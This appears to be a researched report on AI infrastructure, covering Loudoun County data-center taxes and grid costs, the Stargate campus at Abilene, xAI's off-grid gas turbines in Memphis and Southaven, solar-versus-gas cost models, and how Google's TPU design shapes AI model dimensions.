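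Residents have benefited from this. The tax rate on homes fell from $1.285 per $100 of value in the 2012 budget year to $0.805 in 2026. Turner estimates that a data center costs the county 4 cents in services for each dollar of tax it pays, compared with about 25 cents for most businesses and about a dollar for homes. Data centers employ few people, so they add little demand for roads and schools.

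But about two-thirds of the data center revenue comes from taxes on equipment, not on land and buildings. Computers lose value quickly, so the county depends on their owners to keep replacing them. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*, the county has already overestimated its revenue one year because equipment upgrades fell behind schedule, mainly due to problems with the grid.

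In 2023, the board created a reserve for such years. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports that the reserve held $80 million and that a further $47.7 million was proposed. The total would be about a tenth of one year's data center tax. If the tax fell by a quarter, the county would lose $325 million, about two and a half times the reserve. Even after spending the whole reserve, it would have to cut services or raise its other local taxes by about 12 percent. The Loudoun Coalition says the board unanimously supported a 2027 budget that accounts for the end of the building boom. Under that budget, the county pays for some construction with data center money instead of borrowing. This is a sensible use of temporary income because the county will have less debt to repay when the income falls.

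### Who pays for the power

PJM runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for about 66 million people, in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. It also holds auctions in which power companies promise to have their plants available in a future year. All successful bidders get the same price. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that existing customers need 100 units of capacity at a price of 1, and that data centers add 5 units and push the price up to 2. The data centers pay 10, but the existing customers' bill rises from 100 to 200.

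Such auctions can therefore spread the cost of new demand well beyond the companies that cause it. In July 2026 PJM secured 138,318 megawatts for the year beginning in mid-2028 (*PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources*, 2026). The price reached the maximum PJM's rules allow, and the auction still left a larger shortfall in reserves than before (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that auction's cost to data centers, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

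Data centers' share of total costs is smaller because the total includes the electricity itself. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's wholesale costs had risen 46 percent, to $56.7 billion, by late August 2026. Data centers' 9 percent share is about $5 billion.

In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that PJM's auction design and modeling, more than data centers, are the main reason that bills in the region have risen by about 20 percent. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Data centers and PJM could both be responsible, since a badly designed auction can turn a given rise in demand into a much larger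 rise in price.

The best available estimates for Virginia households come from a model by JLARC, the state legislature's research commission, whose results appear in the George Mason policy brief. If data centers grow without limits, a typical Dominion customer would pay about $23 a month more for electricity by 2030 and $37 more by 2040, in constant dollars. If Virginia builds enough power for only half of that growth, the increases would be about $7 and $14. JLARC found in 2024 that data centers were still paying the full cost of serving them but did not expect this to last.

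In November 2025, Virginia's utility regulator created a new class for customers that use 25 megawatts or more. They must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generating capacity, whether they use it or not. An AI company that leaves early still owes much of the money for the lines and plants that Dominion built to serve it, so households are less likely to have to pay for them.

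In August 2026, PJM asked federal regulators to approve an extra auction to cover its capacity shortfall and said that data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). That growth would equal about half of all the capacity PJM secured in July.

AI has a small part in planning the new supply. In April 2025 PJM, Google and Tapestry, a grid project at Google's parent company, announced plans to develop AI tools to speed up PJM's review of power plants waiting to connect. The tools would help check applications and combine separate network models into one. A power plant connected this way is built partly with AI, but the companies proposing plants still choose the sites and PJM still approves them.

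### What counties, courts and voters have stopped

In March 2025 Loudoun's board voted 7–2 to end by-right approval, so developers now need the board's permission for each new data center. But anyone who applied before February 12 of that year can continue under the old rules. Turner counts 60 million square feet of data centers in the pipeline, more than the county already has. The new rule doesn't apply to most of these, and the board is still approving others. *Data Centers in Loudoun*, published by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that campaigns against the industry, lists two approvals in the year before mid-2026. It also notes that the county supported extending the state's sales tax exemption while restricting new buildings.

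That position makes financial sense for Loudoun, because the state gives up the sales tax while the county collects the property tax. The exemption saved data centers $1.9 billion in 2025, while the official estimate when the legislature passed it was $1.5 million. Sowers (2026) reports in *Virginia pushes back on data centers* that opponents argue the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in. An attempt to end the exemption early failed in 2026, although about 72 percent of Virginia voters opposed the exemption in a poll that summer.

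The legislature instead taxed the electricity that data centers use, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years from July 2026. The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year, so in any year the tax can recover less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025.

Courts have achieved the clearest result. In 2023 Prince William County approved the Digital Gateway, which would have been the world's largest data center campus, on 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. Residents sued, and in 2026 an appeals court upheld a decision to block the zoning. The county and one of the two developers gave up that spring, and the other developer gave up that summer. Little had been built on the site when the residents won. It would have been much harder for a court to undo a campus with buildings, customers and a grid connection.

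Data centers have also become an election issue. John McAuliff won a seat in the state legislature in 2025 after campaigning on them, and during his first term the legislature passed his bill to limit emissions from their generators. According to the local news site FFXnow, one member of Loudoun's board is challenging its chair in the 2027 election on a promise to stop the spread of data centers.

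Some construction has moved elsewhere. A developer told Virginia Business that it was impossible to find 500 acres of usable land in Loudoun. His company is building a 485-acre campus farther south in King George County, where local officials approved it unanimously. Data center executives told NOTUS that they were looking harder at other states with similar tax exemptions. Local limits may therefore affect where the next AI system runs more than whether it has enough power.

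### Why Stargate went to Abilene

Abilene was the first site of Stargate, the data center venture that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced in January 2025. The March 2025 plan from the site's developer, Crusoe, has eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts of power, about a quarter of the capacity of all Northern Virginia's data centers.

Northern Virginia's main attraction for data centers was a fast connection to many networks, which is valuable for a service that exchanges data with users all day. A company training an AI model needs that connection much less, because training can keep tens of thousands of chips busy for weeks while they communicate almost entirely with one another. A few extra hundredths of a second between the site and the outside world hardly matter, so the developer can look for power first and then bring in fiber.

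West Texas wind farms often produce more electricity than the transmission lines can carry to the state's cities, so a large customer nearby can use power that would otherwise be wasted. Lancium, the company that prepared the land and grid connection for the Abilene campus, had already been planning large sites in West Texas for bitcoin miners, who also want cheap power and care little about location. AI developers therefore took over something that other people had begun for another purpose, as the builders of nuclear power stations did with a submarine reactor. The campus also has its own gas plant, and developers in Memphis have taken on-site generation much further.

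Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, roughly compare Virginia and Texas. They used language-model software to search company reports, policy documents and news for the locations that six large technology firms prefer, and then projected the firms' electricity use to 2030. Their measure of stress is data center demand divided by the region's total generating capacity. Virginia scores between 0.20 and 0.30, while Texas stays below 0.10. They attribute Texas's advantage to its independent grid, low prices, renewable energy and efficient process for connecting new customers.

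These modeled figures depend on whether growth is assumed to be 15, 25 or 35 percent. A statewide ratio also doesn't show whether the line to a particular site has spare capacity. But the direction fits what Virginia's utility and local officials report. Arthur expected electricity generation to have diminishing returns, and power supply in Loudoun now seems to have them. Each new data center there makes the next one harder to supply, which gives developers a reason to leave even though the fiber and customers remain.

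### How long each part lasts

Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that each layer of AI investment should be judged separately, because one can be sound while another is not. The lifetime of each layer can also be assessed separately.

Estimates of how long the chips last vary. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, estimates one to three years, because heavy use wears them out and better ones soon appear. In their 2025 accounts, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet assumed that their servers would last between five and six years. These figures may be generous, because a longer assumed life makes a company's profits look higher. But an old chip can still do less demanding work after its owner stops using it to train the newest models.

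Replacing the chips at Abilene will probably mean replacing the racks too, because Nvidia sells the chips planned for the campus in complete racks of 72, with liquid-cooling pipes inside. The buildings, the transformers and the larger cooling machinery outside the racks last longer.

The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle had agreed to lease the Abilene campus for 15 years and would spend about $40 billion on roughly 400,000 chips, whose computing power it would sell to OpenAI. The site's owners, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl, had raised $15 billion in debt and equity, including $9.6 billion in loans from JPMorgan.

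| Part of the campus | Lifetime or term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 to 3 years, or 5 to 6 | Kshirsagar; large cloud companies' accounts |
| Racks | Same as the chips | Nvidia sells them as one unit |
| Cooling plant | About 20 years | Typical service lives published by ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers |
| Buildings | 7 to 25 years, or up to 40 | Alphabet's accounts; Amazon's accounts |
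| Substation | About 40 years | US Department of Energy's figure for the average age of large transformers in use |
| Lease | 15 years | Financial Times |
| Debt | Depends on rent from the 15-year lease | Financing that the Financial Times reported |

Oracle will need five generations of chips before the lease ends if each lasts three years, or three generations if each lasts five. It has therefore promised to pay rent on a building for machines that nobody has designed yet. The lenders have taken a related risk, because they depend on that rent, and Oracle depends on AI companies continuing to want computing power at Abilene.

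### When the next racks need more power

According to Turner and colleagues, an ordinary rack in Loudoun uses 10 to 14 kilowatts and an AI rack there uses more than 100. A hall with 12 megawatts available for computers can run 1,000 racks at 12 kilowatts each, but only 100 at 120. The new racks would leave nine-tenths of the floor empty, and the fans that cooled the old ones could not remove so much heat from so small an area. The owner would have to install liquid cooling and new wiring, but could keep the building and the grid connection.

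The alternative is to fill the floor with new racks and ask the utility for ten times as much power. Loudoun's zoning rules do little to prevent this, because they mostly control new buildings, not what goes on inside old ones. Turner warns that stopping construction would slow growth in demand but not solve the problem. He expects AI to push the county's needs above 20 gigawatts by 2030, compared with about 17.9 available if the utilities complete every planned line.

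That forecast is probably too high. It starts from 14.2 gigawatts, which Turner calls a continuation of the recent trend, but repeating the increase of the past five years would bring the county to only about 9 gigawatts. It also seems to assume that owners will replace old racks with AI racks across much of the cluster, but the grid doesn't have the power for that. The delayed upgrades that upset the county's budget suggest the grid connection is already limiting what goes into the buildings.

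Abilene starts from a better position because its halls already have liquid cooling and racks of about 120 kilowatts. But in 2025 Nvidia announced a design that would use up to 600 kilowatts per rack and a new high-voltage system for distributing power inside the building. With the same power connection, Abilene could run only a fifth as many of these racks. The owners would probably have to replace much of the wiring and some of the cooling pipes, but the substation could keep supplying 1.2 gigawatts.

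Newer chips usually do more calculation for the same electricity, so fewer racks can still do as much computing. A later AI system at Abilene could have far more compute than today's, even without new power lines. It would inherit a limit on power, but how much it could do within that limit would depend on the chips available by then.

### What a later builder inherits

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, doubts that the AI boom will leave much that is useful. He argues that after the busts in railroads, electricity and telecoms, society kept the infrastructure even though investors lost their money. Power plants and lines from the 1920s and 1930s lasted forty to fifty years, and much of the fiber from the 1990s is still in use. An AI bust would leave chips that were already out of date. A newcomer could buy them cheaply but couldn't use them to compete, and only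 the few companies rich enough to keep buying new ones would survive.

The spending at Abilene partly supports Kshirsagar. Chips account for $40 billion of the reported $55 billion total, so nearly three-quarters of the money went into the part that will lose its value soonest. Railroad investors put a much larger share into things that lasted. Kshirsagar's other reason is that cloud companies, which own the infrastructure, can see which AI products are selling and make their own, whereas a railroad could not easily see which farms were doing well and start a competing one. Even long-lived infrastructure would then spread its benefits less widely. He allows that models anyone can download might be what remains useful after an AI bust.

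His argument is much weaker as a claim about what constrains later builders, because the cost of an asset is a poor guide to how hard it is to replace. A developer with enough money can order new chips and install them in an existing hall, but money alone won't quickly get a transmission line built across other people's land. In Loudoun, for example, the computers that AOL and its neighbors ran in the 1990s are long gone, but the fiber they left in the ground helped to attract Amazon. If the AI boom ends badly, Abilene will similarly be left with prepared land, large buildings and a power connection for more than a gigawatt.

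This supports the view that sites and grid connections are the longest-lasting parts of the infrastructure, but they don't necessarily bind companies tightly. Stargate's developers went to Texas even though Virginia had the fiber, the skilled workers and the tax exemption. An inherited site is attractive as long as using it is faster or cheaper than starting again, and a power shortage can remove that advantage within a few years. Virginia's 14-year power contracts and Abilene's 15-year lease constrain a company more than the buildings do, because it must keep paying after it stops using the site.

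Leases also determine who can use the infrastructure that lasts. In 2030, Abilene's power connection will still work, but Oracle will have about ten years left on its lease. If another developer built a much better AI system that year and wanted Abilene's power, it would have to rent from Oracle, buy out the lease or find power somewhere else.

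## Off-grid gas power at xAI's Memphis data centers

Developers that can't get enough electricity from the grid can use *off-grid power*, which is generated at or near a data center for its own use, without waiting for a grid connection. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used it to start a very large data center in Memphis, Tennessee, within months. Many of the generators came on trailers and can be towed away, but xAI is replacing them with a permanent power plant, and other developers are following its example with equipment that is harder to move. These installations are more likely than the trailer-mounted generators to constrain anyone later.

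People built this infrastructure for AI. The evidence on Memphis comes mainly from permits, court records and satellite images, while comparisons with other power sources rely on modeling.

### How xAI avoided the wait

Utilities told xAI it would take years to supply its first large cluster of chips, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview. xAI put the chips in a former Electrolux factory and brought in gas generators on trailers. The first generators arrived in June 2024, and the data center, called Colossus, started up that September. Aerial photographs later showed as many as 35 turbines at the site. According to E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center*, the turbines ran for nearly a year without pollution controls or permits under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

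The Tri-State Defender reported that in July 2025 the county health department approved 15 turbines with equipment to limit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The civil rights organisation NAACP (2025) announced an appeal two weeks later. By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 megawatts of grid power from the local utility, and xAI had asked for 150 more. Cleanview's satellite images suggest that the second connection is now complete. xAI has since removed most of the turbines, leaving 12 with a combined capacity of about 198 megawatts.

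Colossus 2 is much larger and has no utility power. Its chips are in Memphis, but its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old Duke Energy power plant. The site still has the plant's high-voltage lines. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it didn't need an air permit for turbines that stayed on their trailers and left within 12 months.

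This limit applied to each machine, and the regulator set no maximum number. Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reports that the company went from 18 turbines in August 2025 to 46 in May 2026 without telling the state in advance. By July there were 69. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists them all, and their rated capacities add up to 1,776 megawatts. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* notes that this rivals the largest power plants in the state. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the data center had 946 megawatts of computing equipment in August 2026 and will have 1,531 in early 2027.

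Under the state's order, xAI could not bring in more temporary turbines after July 15, 2026, and must retire each one by a fixed date. It had removed 11 by the end of August (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*). The schedule requires no more removals until December 17. Thirteen turbines can stay longer than a year, until December 31, because supply problems have delayed the permanent ones. After that date, 42 temporary turbines with a capacity of 1,200 megawatts can remain, and the last must stop by July 14, 2027. The plant could therefore run on temporary turbines for almost two years.

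The permanent plant will have 41 turbines and a similar capacity, about 1,200 megawatts. The state's permit board approved it in March 2026 and upheld the permit after a hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in 2026. Musk expected one new data center to open at the site by the end of November and another in December (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

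### A lawsuit against a plant that was already running

In an April 2026 complaint, the NAACP (2026) argued that xAI had needed permits for the first 27 Southaven turbines. The NAACP estimates that those turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The group wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

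At the end of October, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines do not count as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's contrary view does not bind the court. The ruling does not shut down the plant.

The federal government has tried to stop the suit. In June the Justice Department told the court that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that Grok, the chatbot xAI trains there, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The court turned the department down in October. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit.

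When the NAACP asked for an emergency shutdown in May, xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The turbines are temporary and easy to tow away, but they became harder to shut down once a large data center depended on them. The Southaven plant had been running for months when the NAACP sued, so a judge who wanted to close it would have to weigh the losses of everyone who uses the chips. Virginia residents, by contrast, stopped the Digital Gateway before anyone had built much of it.

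### The queue, and what companies pay to leave it

A large new customer normally applies to the local utility, whose engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load. If they can't, the customer waits for someone to build more. The energy economist Fowlie (2026) says in *Buying Time, Burning Gas* that a grid connection can take four to seven years. Fowlie adds that utilities generally serve applicants in order, so a company that would pay billions to connect sooner can't buy a place at the front.

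Demand for power has grown much faster than utilities can respond. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that requests from large customers in Texas rose from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 by November 2025. A utility in Ohio signed no new agreements with data centers between March 2023 and July 2025 while it studied how to serve them.

Fowlie reports that about 2 gigawatts of off-grid power supply American data centers today and that developers have announced or planned another 90. Both figures come from Thomas's company, Cleanview, which found 59 projects. In mid-2026, about 2 percent of the total capacity was operating, about 1 percent was under construction, 36 percent had permits, and the remaining 60 percent was announced or in early planning. xAI owned three-quarters of the operating capacity. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*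 (2026) reports a separate count by BloombergNEF, which found 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating worldwide and about 114 planned.

Many of these plans will fail. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Texas project that its developer says is under construction, although satellite images show no noticeable activity for months. The developer has no tenant, so it can't borrow the money to build. Cleanview expects between 5 and 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027, so developers will still be able to decide then whether to build most of the 90 gigawatts.

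Off-grid power costs more than grid power. In Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building two 200-megawatt gas plants for Meta under a ten-year contract, at a reported price of $140 to $160 per megawatt-hour. Fowlie compares this with $90 to $95 for grid power. At full load, the two plants would produce about 3.5 million megawatt-hours a year. At $150 per megawatt-hour rather than $92, Meta would pay about $200 million more a year, or $2 billion over the contract.

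The extra cost is high for electricity but small compared with an AI company's revenue. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which would be $4 billion to $4.8 billion for 400 megawatts. The extra cost over all ten years is about six months of that revenue. Some of the revenue also has to pay for chips that soon go out of date, but Meta's choice makes sense if the alternative is to wait at least four years.

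Fowlie's main argument is that speed can be worth this much to a company without being worth it to society. When companies race, much of the winner's gain is profit its rivals would otherwise have made. The public gains only from having the technology sooner.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a six-month lead is worth $10 billion to a company, but $9 billion of that comes at its rivals' expense, so the public benefit is $1 billion. If the turbines that make the lead possible cause $2 billion of damage, society is worse off. A fine equal to the damage won't prevent this, because the company still comes out $8 billion ahead. Actual fines can be much smaller. New Jersey recently fined a data center company $1.1 million after satellite pictures revealed 62 gas generators on its site.

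How far Fowlie's argument applies depends on how much of the private gain comes from rivals, which can't be inferred from electricity prices. The public benefit could be large if AI produces valuable medicines six months earlier, but negative if it produces a serious accident that much sooner. Fowlie notes that some leading AI labs are calling for a slower pace, which suggests they don't think the public gains from every month they save.

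### Why gas and not solar

Almost all the off-grid capacity that developers are building burns gas, even in sunny West Texas. Yet the most detailed cost comparison so far favors solar in most places. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) modeled a data center with 100,000 chips at sites across the continental United States. It found that solar panels with batteries were the cheapest source in 85 percent of locations, once the value of starting sooner was included.

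The model calculates how much electricity the data center needs in each hour, using measured loads from AI training and the local weather. It then finds the cheapest solar, gas or grid system that meets this demand in at least 99 percent of hours. The cost of solar depends more on the worst run of cloudy days than on average sunshine. A site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but each unit of electricity costs nearly three times as much at the Californian site because it needs more panels and batteries to get through bad weather.

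Finally, the model adds the value of the computing that the owner loses during construction. Newkirk and colleagues price each idle chip at $2.40 an hour, the market rent for an Nvidia H100. The adjusted cost of electricity is

(cost of building and running the system + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered,

with future amounts discounted at 7 percent a year.

The lost computing usually matters much more than the electricity price. A year's delay for 100,000 chips costs about $2.1 billion (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 per chip-hour). The same chips and the machines around them use about 800,000 megawatt-hours a year. In West Texas the model's best solar system supplies electricity at $270 per megawatt-hour, so a year of it would cost about $216 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of the delay.

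| Power source | Time until it runs | Share of locations where it is cheapest | Share if a gas plant takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | 2 years | 85% | 56% |
| New gas plant | About 4 years | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years | 15% | 9% |

The winning solar design distributes direct current, which panels produce and chips use. Avoiding the conversion to alternating current and back reduces lifetime energy costs by 18 percent on average. The grid would become the better choice in half the locations only if the rent for a chip fell from $2.40 to $1.61 an hour.

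But the model's gas plant takes three or four years because its owner has to wait for new turbines, while xAI had its first cluster running within about three months of the first generators' arrival. If solar is the better choice because it is two years faster than gas, turbines on trailers should beat solar for the same reason. The study is good evidence that the value of time matters most in choosing a power source, but it doesn't compare solar with the equipment that the fastest developers have used.

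Fowlie guesses that developers avoid solar because panels, inverters and batteries can arrive late, and because a solar farm is hard to move to another site. Space is probably another reason. Newkirk and colleagues assume 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. If panels average a fifth of their rated output, a data center that uses 1,000 megawatts around the clock needs at least 5,000 megawatts of panels, which would cover about 33 square miles. Land is cheap enough that the area hardly affects the costs in their model, but a developer would have trouble finding that much land beside Memphis.

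Without the adjustment for speed, large gas plants are cheaper than solar in most places. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) reaches the same ranking for a *combined-cycle* plant, which uses waste heat from its turbine to generate more electricity. Three companies make about 80 percent of the large turbines for such plants, and these turbines are reportedly on back order into the 2030s.

Because efficient turbines are scarce, developers have bought almost anything that turns gas into electricity, including piston engines and turbines derived from jet engines. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, a company that is designing a passenger jet and had never sold a power generator. Small machines like these generally burn more gas than a combined-cycle plant for the same electricity and produce more pollution, so the shortage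 has made the off-grid boom dirtier than it would otherwise be.

### What can leave and what stays

The trailer turbines are the least likely part of the Memphis system to cause lock-in. Fowlie says xAI has already moved some from the first Colossus to the second, and that mobile turbines have option value because an owner can use them elsewhere or keep them as backup once the site has grid power. SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy about $2 billion of these turbines. But being able to move them protects an owner only if somebody still wants them. If demand for AI fell everywhere, many companies would try to sell turbines at once.

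Other parts are harder to move. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reports that xAI built a gas main to supply the first Colossus. A main has little use anywhere else. The 41 permanent turbines at Southaven will stand on foundations. xAI has also ordered five much larger turbines, totaling 1.9 gigawatts. Meta's ten-year contracts in Ohio will outlast most of the chips they supply.

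Turbine factories may have the widest effect. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that the three largest manufacturers are expanding production and that an Italian competitor has returned to the United States. Once companies have paid for new production lines, they have reason to keep selling turbines, at lower prices if necessary. The added capacity could make later gas plants easier to build, although the present turbine shortage makes each additional plant harder to build.

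In 2000 the scholar Gregory Unruh introduced the term *carbon lock-in* for the way industrial economies become committed to fossil fuels as technology and institutions reinforce each other. In his account, companies build fossil fuel plants, and engineers, lenders and regulators learn to work with them. Laws and business habits develop around those plants, which makes the next one easier to approve and finance than an unfamiliar alternative. A cleaner technology can therefore struggle even if it could compete from an equal start.

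Governments have begun to make it easier for later AI developers to burn gas, though they don't require it. In 2025 Ohio gave off-grid plants a 45-day approval process without public hearings, and New Mexico let independent local power systems avoid its renewable energy requirements. In Southaven, the federal government has defended a gas plant because an AI company depends on it.

A data center can also remain dependent on gas after its developers drop turbines. In New Mexico, Oracle and its partner replaced the gas turbines and diesel generators planned for a Stargate campus with fuel cells, partly because residents objected to the pollution. The fuel cells emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide, but they also need gas. The state blocked the pipeline that would have supplied them, which put the campus's 2027 opening in doubt.

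The first Colossus is evidence against strong lock-in, because xAI replaced many of its turbines with grid power within about a year of starting up. The switch reduced gas burning at the site, but some of the grid's electricity also comes from gas. Southaven, by contrast, is moving from temporary to permanent gas power. Across the country, little of the planned capacity has been built, so the outcome is still open.

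### Cheap power, stranded plants or a longer queue

A later AI system could inherit cheap power from these plants once somebody has paid for them. When Meta's contract ends, the owner of the Ohio plants can keep running them as long as fuel and upkeep cost less than grid power. To replace them, a new solar plant would have to cover all its costs, including construction, for less than the gas plants spend on fuel and upkeep. Nobody would have built the Ohio plants at $150 just to get cheap electricity, but ten years later they may be so cheap to run that the owner keeps them open, and a hurried choice could become carbon lock-in.

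The plants could instead lose their customers. Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with xAI, has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at the two Colossus sites, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If a later system needed less computing or ran somewhere else, SpaceX would be left with a large power plant and no obvious buyer for its output. An advantage of off-grid power is that this loss would fall mainly on the company that built it.

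Utility customers have less protection. Harress reports that Entergy, a utility in Louisiana, is building roughly $20 billion of power infrastructure for a Meta data center. In October 2026 an Entergy executive conceded that ordinary customers might have to pay for part of it if Meta leaves early. They might also have to pay if Meta stays for its full 20-year agreement, because some of the power plants will not be paid off by then.

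Off-grid power could also lengthen the queue for grid connections that it was meant to avoid. Thomas finds that many developers build their own plants first and seek a grid connection later. In Virginia, for example, the data center company Vantage has run a site on eight gas turbines since September 2025 but still plans to connect. Each such company takes up a place in the queue while its data center is already earning money, and newcomers have to wait behind it.

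The effect would be smaller if these companies connected their generators to the grid too. Meta's data center in El Paso will have 813 small gas generators with a total capacity of 366 megawatts. They will serve only Meta for the first five years, after which the local utility may connect them to its grid. If Meta then used less power than the generators produced, other customers could use the rest.

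Newcomers face a second queue, for large turbines, behind xAI and others that have already placed orders. More turbine factories should shorten this queue, and automated factories could shorten it faster. But xAI's use of turbines on trailers may have become harder to copy. If the court's view of "mobile sources" prevails, a developer that starts in 2027 will probably need air permits before running similar machines. xAI would still have the data centers, gas supply and customers it gained by starting without permits.

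Those customers include competitors such as Anthropic, which took over all the computing capacity of the first Colossus in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The site, which xAI rushed to build for its own models, now runs Anthropic's models.

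## Google's chips and the AI systems that help design them

Power supplies and buildings influence where a later AI system runs. Chips can also influence how developers design it, because a given chip runs some kinds of AI model more cheaply than others. Google develops its own AI chips, called *tensor processing units* (TPUs), and its engineers use AI systems to help design them. This is the clearest current example of AI systems helping to build the hardware that later ones will run on.

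Google designs its TPUs to run AI and uses AI for part of the design work, but people still decide what kind of chip to make. The evidence on how well models fit the chips comes from specifications and measurements, while most figures for AI's contribution to the design come from the companies that sell the AI.

### A grid that has to stay full

A large language model consists mostly of matrices, which are big tables of numbers, and training or running it largely means multiplying them. Multiplying two matrices that each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications but uses only two million numbers, so a chip can use each number a thousand times after fetching it from memory. TPUs specialise in this kind of work, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

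A TPU is built around a grid of cells that each multiply and add. The chip loads some of the model's numbers into the grid and holds them there while the input data flows across. Each cell passes its partial result to the next, so the chip doesn't have to write each one to memory. Up to the fifth generation, the grid measured 128 by 128 cells. In recent TPUs, including the seventh generation, Ironwood, it measures 256 by 256 and can do four times as many multiplications at once.

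The larger grid is only that much faster when it is full. When a matrix is too narrow, the software fills the gap with zeros, and many cells just multiply by zero. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) give the example of attention, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones. Attention has several "heads", each with a fixed width. The heads in Meta's Llama 3 8B are 128 wide and fill only half of Ironwood's grid, while those in OpenAI's gpt-oss are 64 wide and fill a quarter.

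The table shows how much this could slow training. The last column is based on the assumption that these multiplications would take 10 percent of the training time in a model that fitted perfectly. The 10 percent figure is invented.

| Width of each head | Share of the older grid in use | Share of Ironwood's grid in use | Total training time on Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
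| 128 | 100% | 50% | 110 |
| 64 | 50% | 25% | 130 |

If a model whose dimensions fit a TPU well cost $1 billion to train, using attention heads 64 wide would add $300 million. The same heads add almost nothing to the cost on Nvidia's chips, which work on smaller blocks, so a width that makes sense for a developer using Nvidia chips can be expensive on a TPU.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker used examples from early computing to argue that this can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures when they are tried on the wrong machines. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, became widely used only after researchers began running them on graphics chips developed for video games. Hooker warned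 that more specialised chips would make it increasingly costly to try unusual ideas.

Once a type of model runs well on the available chips, more people use it, programmers write better software for it, and chip designers have more reason to support it, which is a form of increasing returns. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. It suggests that chips built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. The warning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that diffusion would have done better on suitable chips.

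There is better evidence that hardware influences the dimensions of models. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a Sequoia podcast interview, the research firm's founder said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek chose the dimensions of its V3 model to suit one generation of Nvidia chips, and those of V4 to suit the next generation and Huawei's chips. According to Patel, TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly but are excellent for Google's own. He also said that Google fitted Gemini 3 to one generation of TPU and Gemini 3's successor to the next. Outsiders can check the dimensions of DeepSeek's models because the company publishes them, but for Gemini they have to rely on Patel's sources.

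How well a model fits the TPU also affects whether it gets good software. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that engineers need weeks to make a well-fitting model run efficiently on TPUs, while a badly fitting one needs new low-level programs to catch up with Nvidia. According to SemiAnalysis' *Matrix Multiply Unit*, Google began its latest effort to serve outside models with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, partly because the model's dimensions fit. On this model, Ironwood produced up to 50 percent more output per dollar than Nvidia's B200. The advantage would probably be smaller for a model that Google had not picked for its fit.

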